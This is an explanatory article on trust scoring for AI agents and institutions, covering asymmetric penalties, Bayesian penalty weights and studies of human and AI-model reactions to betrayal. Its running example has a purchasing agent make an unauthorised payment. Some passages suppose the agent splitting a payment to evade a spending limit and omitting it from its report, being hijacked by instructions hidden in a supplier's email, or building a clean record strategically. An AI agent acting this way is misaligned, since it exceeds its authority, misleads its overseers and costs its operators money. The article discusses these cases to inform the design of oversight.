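# Asymmetric trust decay: penalising betrayed trust more than unknown trust, and graduated sanctions for agents and institutions

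## What asymmetric trust decay is

Asymmetric trust decay is a rule for updating a trust score, a number that estimates how reliably an agent will behave. One violation lowers the score by more than one good action raises it. The agent may be a person, a company or a piece of software. Much of the recent design work concerns AI agents that place orders, move money and deal with one another. A stronger version of the rule ranks an agent that has betrayed trust below an unknown agent. Both versions are in tension with the political economist Elinor Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions, under which penalties start mild and increase with repeated violations.

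Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy supplies. The agent completes 20 orders without a fault, then makes one unauthorised payment. Its manager has to decide what the agent may do tomorrow, and whether a new agent with no payment history would be safer.

### What goes into a trust score and what it controls

The trust score is based on a log of the agent's behaviour. Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for the company's agent-governance software, lists tool calls, policy checks, handshakes with other agents and security events among the things that change the score. For the purchasing agent, the log would record each order, each check of an order against the spending rules, and the payment.

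An odd entry in such a log may be an anomaly or a violation. An anomaly is behaviour outside an agent's normal pattern, such as an order placed at three in the morning. A violation is an act that someone has confirmed broke a rule, and the payment counts as one because the manager has checked that nobody approved it. Working systems often fail to separate the two clearly. In Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.1.0*, a code library for scoring agents, one function subtracts the same 50 points for any interaction that is "failed or suspicious". *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), the design of a memory store for several AI agents, subtracts 0.025 for an anomalous burst of activity and only 0.02 for contradictory entries. Microsoft (2026) also describes a scheme in which agents declare their planned actions. When an agent attempts something else, the software can log the attempt, block it, or let it through while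 lowering the trust score and raising an alert. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is much stricter and lets trust change only after an outside party has judged the outcome. The distinction matters more as the penalty grows, because a heavy penalty for anomalies will fall on some agents that did nothing wrong.

Somebody also has to maintain the trust score, and the simplest arrangement is for whoever runs the agents to keep it in their own software. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an individual's working draft for an internet protocol, proposes outside issuers modelled on credit bureaus. An issuer would collect evidence of an agent's conduct, compute a score between 0 and 1 by its own proprietary formula, then date and sign it. Two issuers could score the same agent differently, as two bureaus may with the same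 borrower. Reputation records can also be public. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a protocol that keeps registries of identity, reputation and validation on a blockchain, so that an agent can look up a counterpart it has never met.

The score is used to control things, most obviously permissions. In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an article on Microsoft's open-source blog, mosiddi (2026) describes four "rings" of access based on a score from 0 to 1,000. An agent needs at least 900 for full system access, 700 for elevated tools and 400 for standard tools. Below 400, it can only read files in a sandbox. Agents can also use the score to choose partners. In the same software, one agent can require a score of at least 700 from another before dealing with it.

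A trust score can also control how much an agent is checked, and some researchers define trust by the amount of checking. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models a player who checks every move of a partner until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin. The player then makes only occasional spot checks. If a spot check finds a defection, the player goes back to checking every move for the rest of the game, which is a very lopsided rule. In the experiments of *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the more capable AI models also cut their checks on a proven partner, by roughly 60 to 85 per cent, while smaller models barely adjusted. An agent with a high score gets fewer checks, so its violations are more likely to go unrecorded, and a record of 20 clean orders may partly reflect a lack of close checking.

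### Three processes that share the name "decay"

Asymmetric trust decay concerns the drop in trust after a violation. Engineers also use "decay" for at least two other processes, neither of which involves wrongdoing: time decay, in which a score changes merely because time passes, and the discounting of old evidence.

mosiddi uses "trust decay" to mean only time decay, in which an agent that was trusted last week and has been silent since gradually loses its standing. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) simulated this effect for skills, packaged add-ons that extend what an agent can do. Trust in a skill abandoned by its maintainers fell from 0.85 to 0.35 after 90 days and to 0.14 after 180, without any misconduct.

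The effect of decay depends on the value the score drifts towards. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* it drifts towards 0.5, the score of an agent with no record, and covers half the remaining distance every 30 days. An inactive agent with a good record therefore loses trust, but one with a bad record gains it, and would rise from 0.2 to 0.35 in a month. Microsoft's library instead multiplies a known agent's score by 0.95 for every hour without an update, so that it falls towards zero, while an unknown agent keeps its starting score of 500. Under the default settings each success adds 10 points, so the purchasing agent would have about 700 after 20 orders in quick succession. After seven idle hours it would rank below an unknown agent, even though it had not yet made the unauthorised payment. A designer who saw only the final ranking could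 mistake this penalty on idleness for a penalty on betrayal.

Discounting changes the weight of the evidence, which in turn changes the score. Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Dynamics*, an informal online guide, writes it as a sum in which older observations count for less. If the 20 orders date from last year and the payment from yesterday, the payment dominates, but newer orders would outweigh an old payment. Discounting can also apply to offences alone. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) models Ostrom's sanctions with a counter of each player's past defections, which sets the size of the next penalty. A "forgetting" mechanism can shrink the counter over time, so that past defections are gradually forgiven.

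### Why unknown and betrayed are different states

Unknown trust is the state of an agent with no record, and the newcomer score represents this state as a number. Betrayed trust is the state of an agent that broke a rule or an expectation after someone trusted it. The two get confused because a single number can represent both.

In *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), the computer scientist Stephen Marsh placed trust on a scale from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1, which would be blind trust and so, for Marsh, hardly trust at all. Zero means no trust, which Marsh said could arise in several ways. The truster may never have met the other agent, may be impartial about it, may have just met it and extend no trust to strangers in general, or may have trusted it before it behaved badly. A manager who sees only the zero cannot tell which of these led to it.

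Marsh's notation has a true-or-false entry for whether one agent knows another, separate from the trust value. It also has two thresholds for that value. An agent above the upper threshold is trusted, one below the lower threshold is distrusted, and one in between is merely not trusted. Marsh argued against giving anyone a −1, which means complete distrust, at a first meeting because that requires a judgement about past conduct.

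The two numbers are also based on different agents' behaviour. In Marsh's account, trust in a stranger comes from "basic trust", a general disposition that the truster has built up from all its earlier dealings. A newcomer's score therefore depends on how other agents behaved, while a betrayer's score depends on its own conduct. This affects what a manager should do next, even when the numbers are the same. With an unknown agent, it makes sense to gather evidence, and the first few orders should move the score a lot. With a betrayer, the manager already has evidence, and the pressing task is to find out why the violation happened.

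Marsh also held that trust depends on the situation, giving the example of a brother you would trust to drive you to the airport but not to fly the plane. The unauthorised payment is strong evidence about how the purchasing agent handles money, but much weaker evidence about whether it can compare suppliers' prices.

A decade later, Marsh and Dibben (2005), in *Trust, Untrust, Distrust and Mistrust*, named the states below full trust. Their scheme is based on a cooperation threshold, the level of trust a truster needs before relying on another agent in a given situation.

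- *Untrust* is trust above zero but below that threshold: some confidence, though too little for the task.
- *Distrust* is trust below zero, an expectation that the other agent will actively work against the truster.
- *Mistrust* is misplaced trust, usually recognised only afterwards. The model is misinformation, which may be an honest mistake, as against disinformation, which is deliberate.

In these terms, the manager mistrusted the purchasing agent. Whether untrust or distrust should follow depends on the cause. If the agent misread an approval, it was less competent than the manager thought. Untrust then fits, and the agent can keep working under closer checks. If the agent was disposed to make such payments from the start, distrust fits. Marsh and Dibben suggest that trust should fall by a small percentage of its original level if the betrayal was unintended, and by far more if the other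 agent was already inclined to betray. They give no figures, and a log of actions often won't show which case applies.

The two authors also did not settle what the middle of the scale means, asking only in passing, "what is a trust value of zero anyway?" Marsh answers in *Can We See It?*, a 2021 textbook chapter, that zero means there is too little information to judge either way. This definition is clearer than the one in the thesis, but it does not cover an agent whose trust value fell to zero through bad behaviour. The chapter also widens mistrust to cover any mistaken decision, including distrusting someone who did not deserve it.

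### The weak claim and the strong claim

The weak claim is that a violation should move the score more than a good act does. Current designs commonly follow this rule. Microsoft's library adds 10 points for a success and subtracts 50 for a failure. In *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a simulation platform for agents that both cooperate and compete, trust erodes at three times the rate it builds. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a security protocol for AI agents, demotes an agent immediately after one violation but never promotes it because of a single event.

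The strong claim is that an agent that betrays trust should end up below a newcomer. This does not follow from the weak claim, as the purchasing agent shows. Ignoring time decay, under Microsoft's default numbers, 20 clean orders raise its score from 500 to 700, and the unauthorised payment lowers it to 650. A failure subtracts five times what a success adds, but the agent still scores 150 points more than a newcomer. Its score would fall below 500 only after five such payments. In the ring scheme that mosiddi describes, the agent would lose its elevated tools after the first payment but keep the standard ones, while a new agent would start in the sandbox. A plain success rate penalises the agent even less, giving it 0.95 for 20 good outcomes in 21. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* prescribes a cautious lower estimate for high-stakes decisions,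 but even that comes to about 0.77, compared with 0.5 for an unknown agent.

The strong claim can also hold where penalties are light. *SuperLocalMemory* starts every agent at 1.0. If 1.0 is also the maximum, good conduct cannot raise an agent above newcomers, and any violation puts it below them, however small the penalty. So an agent's rank relative to newcomers depends on their starting score and the length of its own record as much as on the size of the penalty.

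The case for the weak claim rests on what a single act reveals and what it costs. An unreliable purchasing agent would still complete most orders properly, so one more clean order tells the manager little. An unauthorised payment tells the manager a lot, and may lose more money than many good orders save. The strong claim compares the agent with newcomers, so it needs an estimate of how often brand-new agents make unauthorised payments, which the old agent's record can't provide. If a third of newcomers would make one within their first 20 orders, the manager may be better off with the agent whose fault is already known. If almost none would, the replacement looks safer, provided that it really is a different agent. A new copy of the same model with the same instructions may well have the same fault, with no record to reveal it.

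## How people and AI agents react to broken trust

People usually give bad news about someone more weight than good news, which is the human version of the weak claim. The effect is smaller than the penalties in current trust-scoring software, and it can shrink or reverse depending on what people already think of the other party. There is less evidence for the strong claim because few experiments compare a stranger with someone who broke trust.

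### Good and bad news about a nuclear plant

Much of this research goes back to a survey by the psychologist Paul Slovic, whose *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Respondents read 45 possible news items about a nuclear power plant in their community and reported how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. The plant was fictitious, and people rated each item as though it were the only one (Slovic, 1998, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*).

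Slovic originally reported only how often people chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, analysed all the answers, on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad items lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and good items raised it by 3.07, so one bad item cancelled about one and a half good ones. That ratio is well below the five to one in Microsoft's library or the three to one in *Coopetition-Gym v1*. The survey doesn't show which ratio is right, because it measured points on a rating scale rather than completed orders. The items also varied widely in seriousness. Falsified records lowered trust the most, while a failure to give to local charities hardly lowered it.

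Much of the asymmetry comes from single events. In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, White and Eiser (2005) sorted Slovic's items into events, such as an accident at a plant in another state, and policies, such as careful selection and training of staff. They also ran a new study with items that separated the two more clearly. The table gives the average size of the change in trust. The new study used a shorter scale, so only the ratios can be compared between the studies.

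| Items | Bad news | Good news | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's items, events | 5.10 | 2.50 | 2.0 |
| Slovic's items, policies | 4.35 | 3.64 | 1.2 |
| New items, events | 1.55 | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| New items, policies | 1.68 | 1.69 | 1.0 |

Slovic's explanation is that bad news tends to arrive as a definite incident, such as an accident or a lie, while a day of safe operation hardly seems like an event. A behaviour log removes that difference by recording every clean order as an event, so the purchasing agent gains points for orders that a human manager might never have noticed. People in the second study gave good news about policies as much weight as bad news, which suggests that credit could also come from a new policy, such as a spending limit that blocks unauthorised payments on every future order.

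People's existing attitudes also affect whether good or bad news changes their trust more. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, ran two surveys, covering nuclear power and the food supply. People who distrusted an industry reported less trust than others after both good and bad news, and those who distrusted nuclear power found the bad news more informative. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, asked people in Britain about genetically modified food. Respondents with firm views mostly interpreted the news to fit those views, while the undecided gave more weight to bad news. When White and Eiser adapted their items from nuclear power to the pharmaceutical industry, which respondents viewed less negatively, good policies affected trust more than bad ones.

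Strong prior attitudes can survive a disaster. Eiser and White describe a survey on nuclear power that happened to go out shortly before the Chernobyl accident. When the researchers contacted the same people afterwards, opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. A trust score that followed this pattern would penalise the agents a manager already liked much less than the rest.

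People also care about the kind of mistake and whether anyone admitted it. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, tested eight events that varied in whether managers judged a situation dangerous or safe, whether they were right, and whether they told the public. Caution and openness both raised trust. Being right made less difference, mainly because a needless warning raised trust if the managers were open about it. In one of these experiments, which Eiser and White describe in more detail, trust fell heavily only when managers missed a real danger and kept quiet. Managers who admitted that they had caused a toxic release by ignoring corrosion lost much less trust. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, found that among 393 student nurses, openness about workplace risks raised trust less than a lack of openness lowered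 it. The purchasing agent's manager should therefore consider both the payment and how the agent reported it.

### Reluctance to trust a stranger

Other research concerns people's reluctance to risk betrayal in the first place. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, offered players a choice between a sure $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. In one version, a lottery decided the outcome. In the trust version, a second player decided. This player earned $15 by giving the first player $15, or $22 by leaving the first player with $8. A third version used a lottery but gave a passive second player the same payoffs as in the trust version, to test whether concern for another person's earnings affected the choice.

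Players stated the lowest chance of getting $15 at which they would take the gamble. Someone who cared only about average winnings would say about 29%, since a 29% chance of $15 and a 71% chance of $8 average about $10. The average answer was 37% for the plain lottery, 32% for the lottery with a passive recipient, and 54% when another person decided. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the difference to betrayal aversion, an extra dislike of losing money through someone else's choice. If players valued every dollar equally, the 54% threshold implies that getting $8 after a betrayal felt like getting about $4.10, while the 32% threshold implies that getting $8 from the lottery with a passive recipient felt like getting about $7.65.

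Only 25 to 31 people made the decision in each version, but *Betrayal aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, found the same pattern across six countries, including Brazil, Oman and Switzerland. People generally set a higher threshold when the outcome depended on a person than when it depended on chance.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, got a very different result by asking for a plain yes or no. Each participant had $5 and could keep it or risk it for $10. When the chance of success was 46%, which meant the gamble lost money on average, only 28.6% of participants took the lottery but 54.3% trusted a person. When the chance was 80%, 77.5% took the lottery and 70% trusted a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

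Fetchenhauer and Dunning think both results are real. In their view, people dislike betrayal, but once they face a particular person they dislike signalling distrust even more. Someone naming a threshold is still deciding whether to get involved at all. In another of their experiments, over 60% of people handed over money when they already had a partner, compared with about 35% when they would get one only by agreeing to trust. A refusal also left the partner with $10 in the 2004 experiment but with nothing in the later one, so some people may have trusted to avoid seeming selfish. Fetchenhauer and Dunning cite other data against that explanation but don't rule it out.

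It is also unclear whether the higher threshold measures only betrayal aversion. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that players may dislike losing control or having to judge a stranger, and that their data can't separate these explanations. They favour betrayal aversion because in other experiments employers pay to punish workers who take a high wage and then shirk.

These experiments measure trust in strangers, before anyone has betrayed the people making the decisions, so they are easy to misapply to trust scores. If betrayal aversion should affect a trust score at all, it is a reason to score newcomers lower, which would make it harder to rank betrayers below them.

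### Dishonesty and incompetence

In 1987 the psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston proposed an explanation for why bad acts often affect our impressions of people more than good ones. They argued that an act changes an impression to the extent that it is diagnostic, meaning that it helps an observer tell one kind of person from another. Honest people rarely steal, while dishonest people behave honestly much of the time, so a theft is much more informative than an honest act. In a passage that Eiser and White quote, Skowronski and Carlston wrote that someone who once stole money "probably belongs in the dishonest category", though there is some chance that the person is honest.

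The asymmetry is reversed for ability. One excellent performance is more informative than one poor one, because skilled people sometimes have bad days but unskilled people rarely produce excellent work.

If this is right, a lapse of competence and a breach of integrity deserve different penalties. Suppose the purchasing agent made the unauthorised payment because it misread an email as an approval. It could make up for this lapse of competence by correctly handling a series of similarly ambiguous emails. Now suppose it found that approval was missing and split the payment in two to get under a spending limit. The manager would learn little about the agent's integrity from further clean orders. Trust in the agent should fall further and recover more slowly in this second case.

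Marsh and Dibben's test of intent is hard to apply from a log, but evasion leaves more evidence. A manager can check whether the agent's instructions contained the rule and whether the agent tried another route after the software blocked a payment. If the agent also left the payment out of its report, the manager has a further reason to treat the case as a breach of integrity.

Even under the argument about ability, not every success makes up for an innocent mistake. Completing a standard order is not an excellent performance, so doing it 20 times is weak evidence that the agent can handle ambiguous approvals. The company has also lost the money whatever the cause, so a manager could reasonably suspend the agent's payment rights at once in either case. The manager could then use the cause to decide how far the score falls and how the agent can regain it.

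### What repairs trust

Deception also makes trust harder to repair. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people play a repeated money game with a partner who at first behaved selfishly. Trust recovered after the partner behaved well for several rounds, and a promise to change sped this up. If the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and the same run of good behaviour. So two agents with the same violation and the same later record may deserve different scores if one lied about it.

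Apologies and denials can also repair trust, though their effect depends on the offence. In the 2004 article *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues asked people to judge a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was ignorance of tax rules, but a denial worked better when the accusation was a deliberate misstatement. This result fits Skowronski and Carlston's account. Competent people sometimes make mistakes, so admitting one does the applicant little harm, but admitting dishonesty confirms the more damaging judgement. If evidence of guilt emerged later, however, the applicant was better off having apologised.

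These results describe what persuades people, so a designer should be careful about building them into a trust score. A score that rose after a convincing denial would favour agents that lie well. A language model can also produce an apology very easily, so an apology is weak evidence that its behaviour has changed. The manager would learn more by correcting the instructions and testing the agent on the kind of order that went wrong.

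Bad impressions may also be less fixed than they appear. Eiser and White cite Rothbart and Park's 1986 conclusion that unfavourable traits are "easy to acquire and hard to lose". But in *Beliefs about Bad People Are Volatile*, a 2018 article by Jenifer Siegel and colleagues, participants predicted the choices of strangers who could earn money by giving someone else painful electric shocks. Participants were less certain about the strangers who were more willing to inflict pain, and they revised those beliefs more quickly as new evidence came in.

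Siegel's participants were observers who had not trusted the strangers first, so the experiment does not show that victims of betrayal forgive easily. But it suggests a useful distinction between how low a trust score is and how certain it is. The unauthorised payment should lower the manager's estimate of the agent, and it may also make the manager less sure of that estimate. If it does, the next few pieces of evidence should move the score a lot, in either direction. A designer who makes the score fall sharply and then rise only slowly is assuming that the violation left little doubt about the agent.

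### How six AI models treat a partner that failed

*Trust Between AI Agents*, a June 2026 study by Yujiao Chen of MIT, measures agents' trust in each other through the checks they are willing to pay for. Four agents play a series of escape games, and each holds an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of a four-part password. An agent can see which teammates have endorsed an answer to another puzzle, but not the answer itself. In each round it can pass, pay one coin to look at a puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all surviving agents with their remaining coins, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

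Three of the agents run the model under test. The fourth is a script, and Chen decides in advance when it will be wrong. The other agents aren't told about its mistakes and have to infer them from conflicting endorsements or from the death of a volunteer.

Some models check more than others by default, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless version of itself. The memoryless version reasons normally within a game but carries nothing over to the next, so every partner is new to it. The version with memory keeps a running summary across games. Chen measured trust as how much less a model checks with memory than without it.

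The first three columns of figures below give the average number of checks per game on all teammates. The last two are estimates of how many of those checks were on the scripted partner, calculated by multiplying the total by that partner's share of checks. "One early failure" means the partner was wrong in the first game and right in the next ten, and the averages cover only those ten games.

| Model | No memory | Reliable partner | One early failure | On partner: no memory | On partner: one early failure |
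|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 1.18 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 1.25 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 1.58 | 1.12 |

The four more capable models, listed first in the table, made the cut of roughly 60 to 85% with a reliable partner. GPT-5.4-mini made a smaller cut, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed.

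One failure in the first game affected the models very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking about as much as it would with no memory. Opus and GPT-5.1 fell between that level and their level with a reliable partner. Sonnet checked almost the same amount on average after the early failure as with a reliable partner, so Chen's description of the failure as leaving checks well above the reliable-partner level does not apply to it.

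The models also differed in whom they checked after the failure. GPT-5.1 raised the scripted partner's share of its checks from 7% to 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 3% to 28%. For Opus and Sonnet the share stayed at about a quarter, so they checked teammates that had never made a mistake about as often as the one that had.

The choice of measure affects the strong claim. Three of the four more capable models trusted a team with a once-failed partner more than a team of strangers when judged by total checks, but only the two Claude models did when judged by checks on the partner itself. GPT-5.1 checked the partner almost three times as often as it would check a stranger, and Gemini 3.1 Pro more than nine times as often. Those ratios probably exaggerate the effect, because the scripted partner always holds the fourth puzzle and models tend to check the first two before reaching it. Even so, models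 under identical conditions differed in whether they trusted the once-failed partner more or less than a stranger.

Opus and Sonnet also checked more when a partner failed after a good record. When the partner was reliable for three games and then wrong in the fourth and fifth, Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet 2.87, compared with 1.33 and 2.20 when the partner was always reliable. These averages include the three games before the failures, so they don't measure how much checking increased afterward.

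Chen also varied the spacing of failures. When two failures came in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner, compared with 24% when they came in games one and five. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly changed, so clustering the failures affected whom the models checked more than how often they checked. After failures in the first two games, both Claude models went back to checking the partner about as often as a stranger, or 1.2 times per game.

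Chen suggests that two adjacent failures become a simple story in the running summary, that the partner is unreliable. A rule that counted failures would react at least as strongly to the spread-out pair, since one of its failures is more recent. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because the average for the spread-out pair includes three games played after only one failure. Opus also breaks the pattern. When the adjacent failures came in games four and five, it aimed only 27% of its checks at the partner, less than for the spread-out pair.

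In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at a partner that had failed mid-series after a good start, and 55% at one that had failed at the start. The good opening record seemed to have softened its reaction. The other two models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at the partner that had failed mid-series and 82% at the one that had failed at the start, while Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 43% and 21%. The mid-series failures were more recent by then, which could explain the results for these two models but not for Opus.

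### The cost of never trusting

Suspicion reduced earnings in this game. GPT-5.1 earned the most under every pattern of failures, from 3.80 coins per agent per game with a reliable partner to 2.60 after three early failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash always earned the least, between 0.69 and 1.17 coins. When the partner sometimes failed, 43.8% of Flash's agents survived, compared with 84.4% of GPT-5.1's. Rounds in which nobody volunteered accounted for 99% of Flash's deaths. Its agents checked so much that they rarely committed to an answer.

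The ranking of the other models changed with the conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 3.79 coins with a reliable partner but only 1.92 when the partner failed in the first two games. Sonnet earned less with a reliable partner, 3.08, but still earned 2.71 when the partner failed. A team might prefer Gemini's pattern if it expects few failures and Sonnet's if it expects many.

Chen links the higher earnings to forming trust, but GPT-5.4-mini formed little trust and still earned 3.44 with a reliable partner, more than either Claude model, because it checked little from the start. The rules also favour quick decisions, since hesitation kills an agent every round while a wrong password kills only the volunteer. Heavy checking could work better in a purchasing department, where a delayed order may cost little and a wrong payment a great deal.

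Chen also used small samples, running each model five times with a reliable partner and ten times under each pattern of failures. The puzzles are simple arithmetic, and the scripted partner never reacts to the model's suspicion. The results cover only six model releases in one game, so a designer should test the agents that will work together before relying on the figures.

### Why a score need not copy these reactions

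A trust score need not copy the ways people and models react, and some of those reactions would be faults in a scoring rule. Opus and Sonnet re-checked teammates that had done nothing wrong. Similarly, in an experiment that Eiser and White describe, one doctor's mistake lowered trust in doctors generally. Lowering trust in a whole group could be sensible for copies of one AI model, which may share a fault, but it would be unfair to unrelated agents that merely do the same job.

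A better reason for an asymmetric score would be that it predicts behaviour more accurately. *The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior* (Ignat, Dang and Shalin, 2019) compared a score that punishes misbehaviour with a plain average of past conduct. It used data from two earlier experiments, with 108 and 36 participants, in which people repeatedly sent each other money. The score that punishes misbehaviour usually predicted behaviour better. In the last round of the smaller experiment, it explained 36% of the variation in how much senders gave, compared with 11% for the average, although the average was slightly ahead in rounds seven and eight.

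The comparison still can't show that the extra penalty made the difference, because the score, unlike the average, also tracked each pair of players separately and took account of how their behaviour developed. To isolate the penalty's effect, someone would have to run the score on the same data with and without it and see which version better predicts what people do next.

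## Choosing how far the score falls

A designer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how far a trust score should fall. The calculation depends on how often honest agents break the rules and how often dishonest ones do. The result clearly supports the weak claim, but it supports the strong claim only under further assumptions about why the violation happened.

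### What one violation is worth

Suppose honest purchasing agents make an unauthorised payment on 1% of their orders and dishonest ones on 20%. The odds that an agent is honest are the probability that it is honest divided by the probability that it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, each order multiplies those odds by the probability of its outcome for an honest agent divided by the probability of the same outcome for a dishonest one.

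- An unauthorised payment multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.20, so it divides them by 20.
- A clean order multiplies them by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24.

Fourteen clean orders multiply the odds by almost exactly 20, so they offset one violation. This number depends heavily on the two rates.

| Honest agents violate on | Dishonest agents violate on | A violation divides the odds by | A clean order multiplies them by | Clean orders that offset one violation |
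|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 20 | 1.24 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 20 | 1.02 | 156 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 1.98 | 6 |
| 5% | 20% | 4 | 1.19 | 8 |
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 4 | 1 |

When even dishonest agents rarely violate, a clean order is very weak evidence of honesty, so the asymmetry should be large. It shrinks as dishonest agents violate more often and disappears in the last row, where they do so on most orders. The five-to-one ratio in Microsoft's library would suit a setting where dishonest agents violate on about half their orders. A log that records harmless anomalies as violations might raise the apparent rate for honest agents from 1% to 5%. A recorded violation should then count for 8 clean orders instead of 14, as the fourth row shows. A designer will rarely know either rate well, so it makes sense to try several pairs of rates and see whether the decision changes.

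With the rates in the first row, the purchasing agent's 20 clean orders multiply its odds of honesty by 71. The unauthorised payment divides them by 20, leaving them at about 3.5 times a newcomer's. If half of all newcomers are honest, the agent now has a 78% chance of being honest. Its chance of making an unauthorised payment on the next order is 5.2%, compared with 10.5% for a newcomer. An agent would fall below a newcomer only if it had 14 or fewer clean orders. This argument therefore supports the weak claim but not, by itself, the strong one.

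It can still justify a severe response. Suppose each order saves the company $10 and an unauthorised payment costs it $500. Letting an agent make payments is then worthwhile only if its chance of a violation is below 2%. The purchasing agent's chance was 1.3% before the unauthorised payment and is 5.2% after it, so the manager should suspend its payment rights. Eight clean orders under supervision would bring it back below 2%, while a newcomer would need 14. The manager should account for the cost of a violation when deciding how high a score to require, so the designer does not need to make the score fall further to reflect that cost.

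### When a betrayer should rank below a newcomer

The calculation so far assumes that an agent stays honest or dishonest throughout, and that dishonest agents misbehave at random. Dropping either assumption can lower the betrayer's score below the newcomer's.

The agent may have changed, for example because an attacker hid instructions in a supplier's email or the operator switched to a different model. Suppose there was a 1% chance that someone hijacked the agent just before its last order, and that a hijacked agent makes unauthorised payments half the time. After the unauthorised payment, the chance that it was hijacked is 29%, and the chance of another unauthorised payment on the next order is about 18%. For a newcomer exposed to the same risk, the chance of an unauthorised payment would be about 11%. A longer record hardly helps, because it describes the agent before the change. Even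 if the manager had been certain beforehand that the agent was honest, the chance of another unauthorised payment would be about 17%.

The clean record may also have been built strategically. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

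A strategic cheat handles small orders as well as an honest agent does, so clean small orders can't distinguish the two. Even a few such cheats can change the ranking. Suppose 4% of dishonest agents behave perfectly on small orders but cheat on large ones as often as other dishonest agents do. After 20 clean small orders and a violation on a large one, the purchasing agent's odds of honesty would be slightly below a newcomer's. The 20 orders would have exposed most of the careless cheats, so a large share of the dishonest agents with such a record would be strategic. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback from high-value transactions, which would stop an agent from earning much credit on trivial orders.

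Another reason to lower the score is deterrence, which aims to change behaviour rather than predict it. Suppose the operator earns $5 from each order its agent handles, would gain $500 from an unauthorised payment, and has a 50% chance of getting caught. To deter the payment, the penalty has to cost the operator at least $1,000, or the earnings from 200 orders. These figures don't measure the agent's reliability, so a score that includes a deterrent penalty is a worse guide to which agent is safer. A separate suspension could deter just as well. Deterrence works only if the agent or its operator responds to penalties and can't return under a new name.

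### The Beta score and the penalty weight

Many scoring systems don't sort agents into honest and dishonest. They estimate how often an agent behaves well. In Jøsang and Ismail's system the estimate is

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

where "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad acts. The extra 1 and 2 have the same effect as starting every agent with one imaginary good act and one imaginary bad one, so a newcomer scores 0.5. An agent with seven good acts and one bad one scores 8/10. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is given the record. The score is the average of that curve. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the same formula for trust between users.

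The basic formula treats good and bad acts alike. To make it asymmetric, a designer can multiply the bad acts by a penalty weight, Ψ, which is the number of good acts that one violation counts for:

score = (good + 1) / (good + Ψ × bad + 2)

The purchasing agent scores 21/22, or 0.955, after 20 clean orders. The table shows the effect of the unauthorised payment under different weights.

| Penalty weight Ψ | Score after the violation | Further clean orders needed to regain 0.955 |
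|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.913 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.656 | 210 |
| 14 | 0.583 | 294 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 420 |
| 40 | 0.339 | 840 |

At Ψ = 20, the agent has the same score as a newcomer. One violation puts an agent below a newcomer when Ψ exceeds its number of clean acts. With a fixed weight, the strong claim therefore holds only for agents with short records. At Ψ = 20, an agent with 21 clean orders would still score above a newcomer after one violation.

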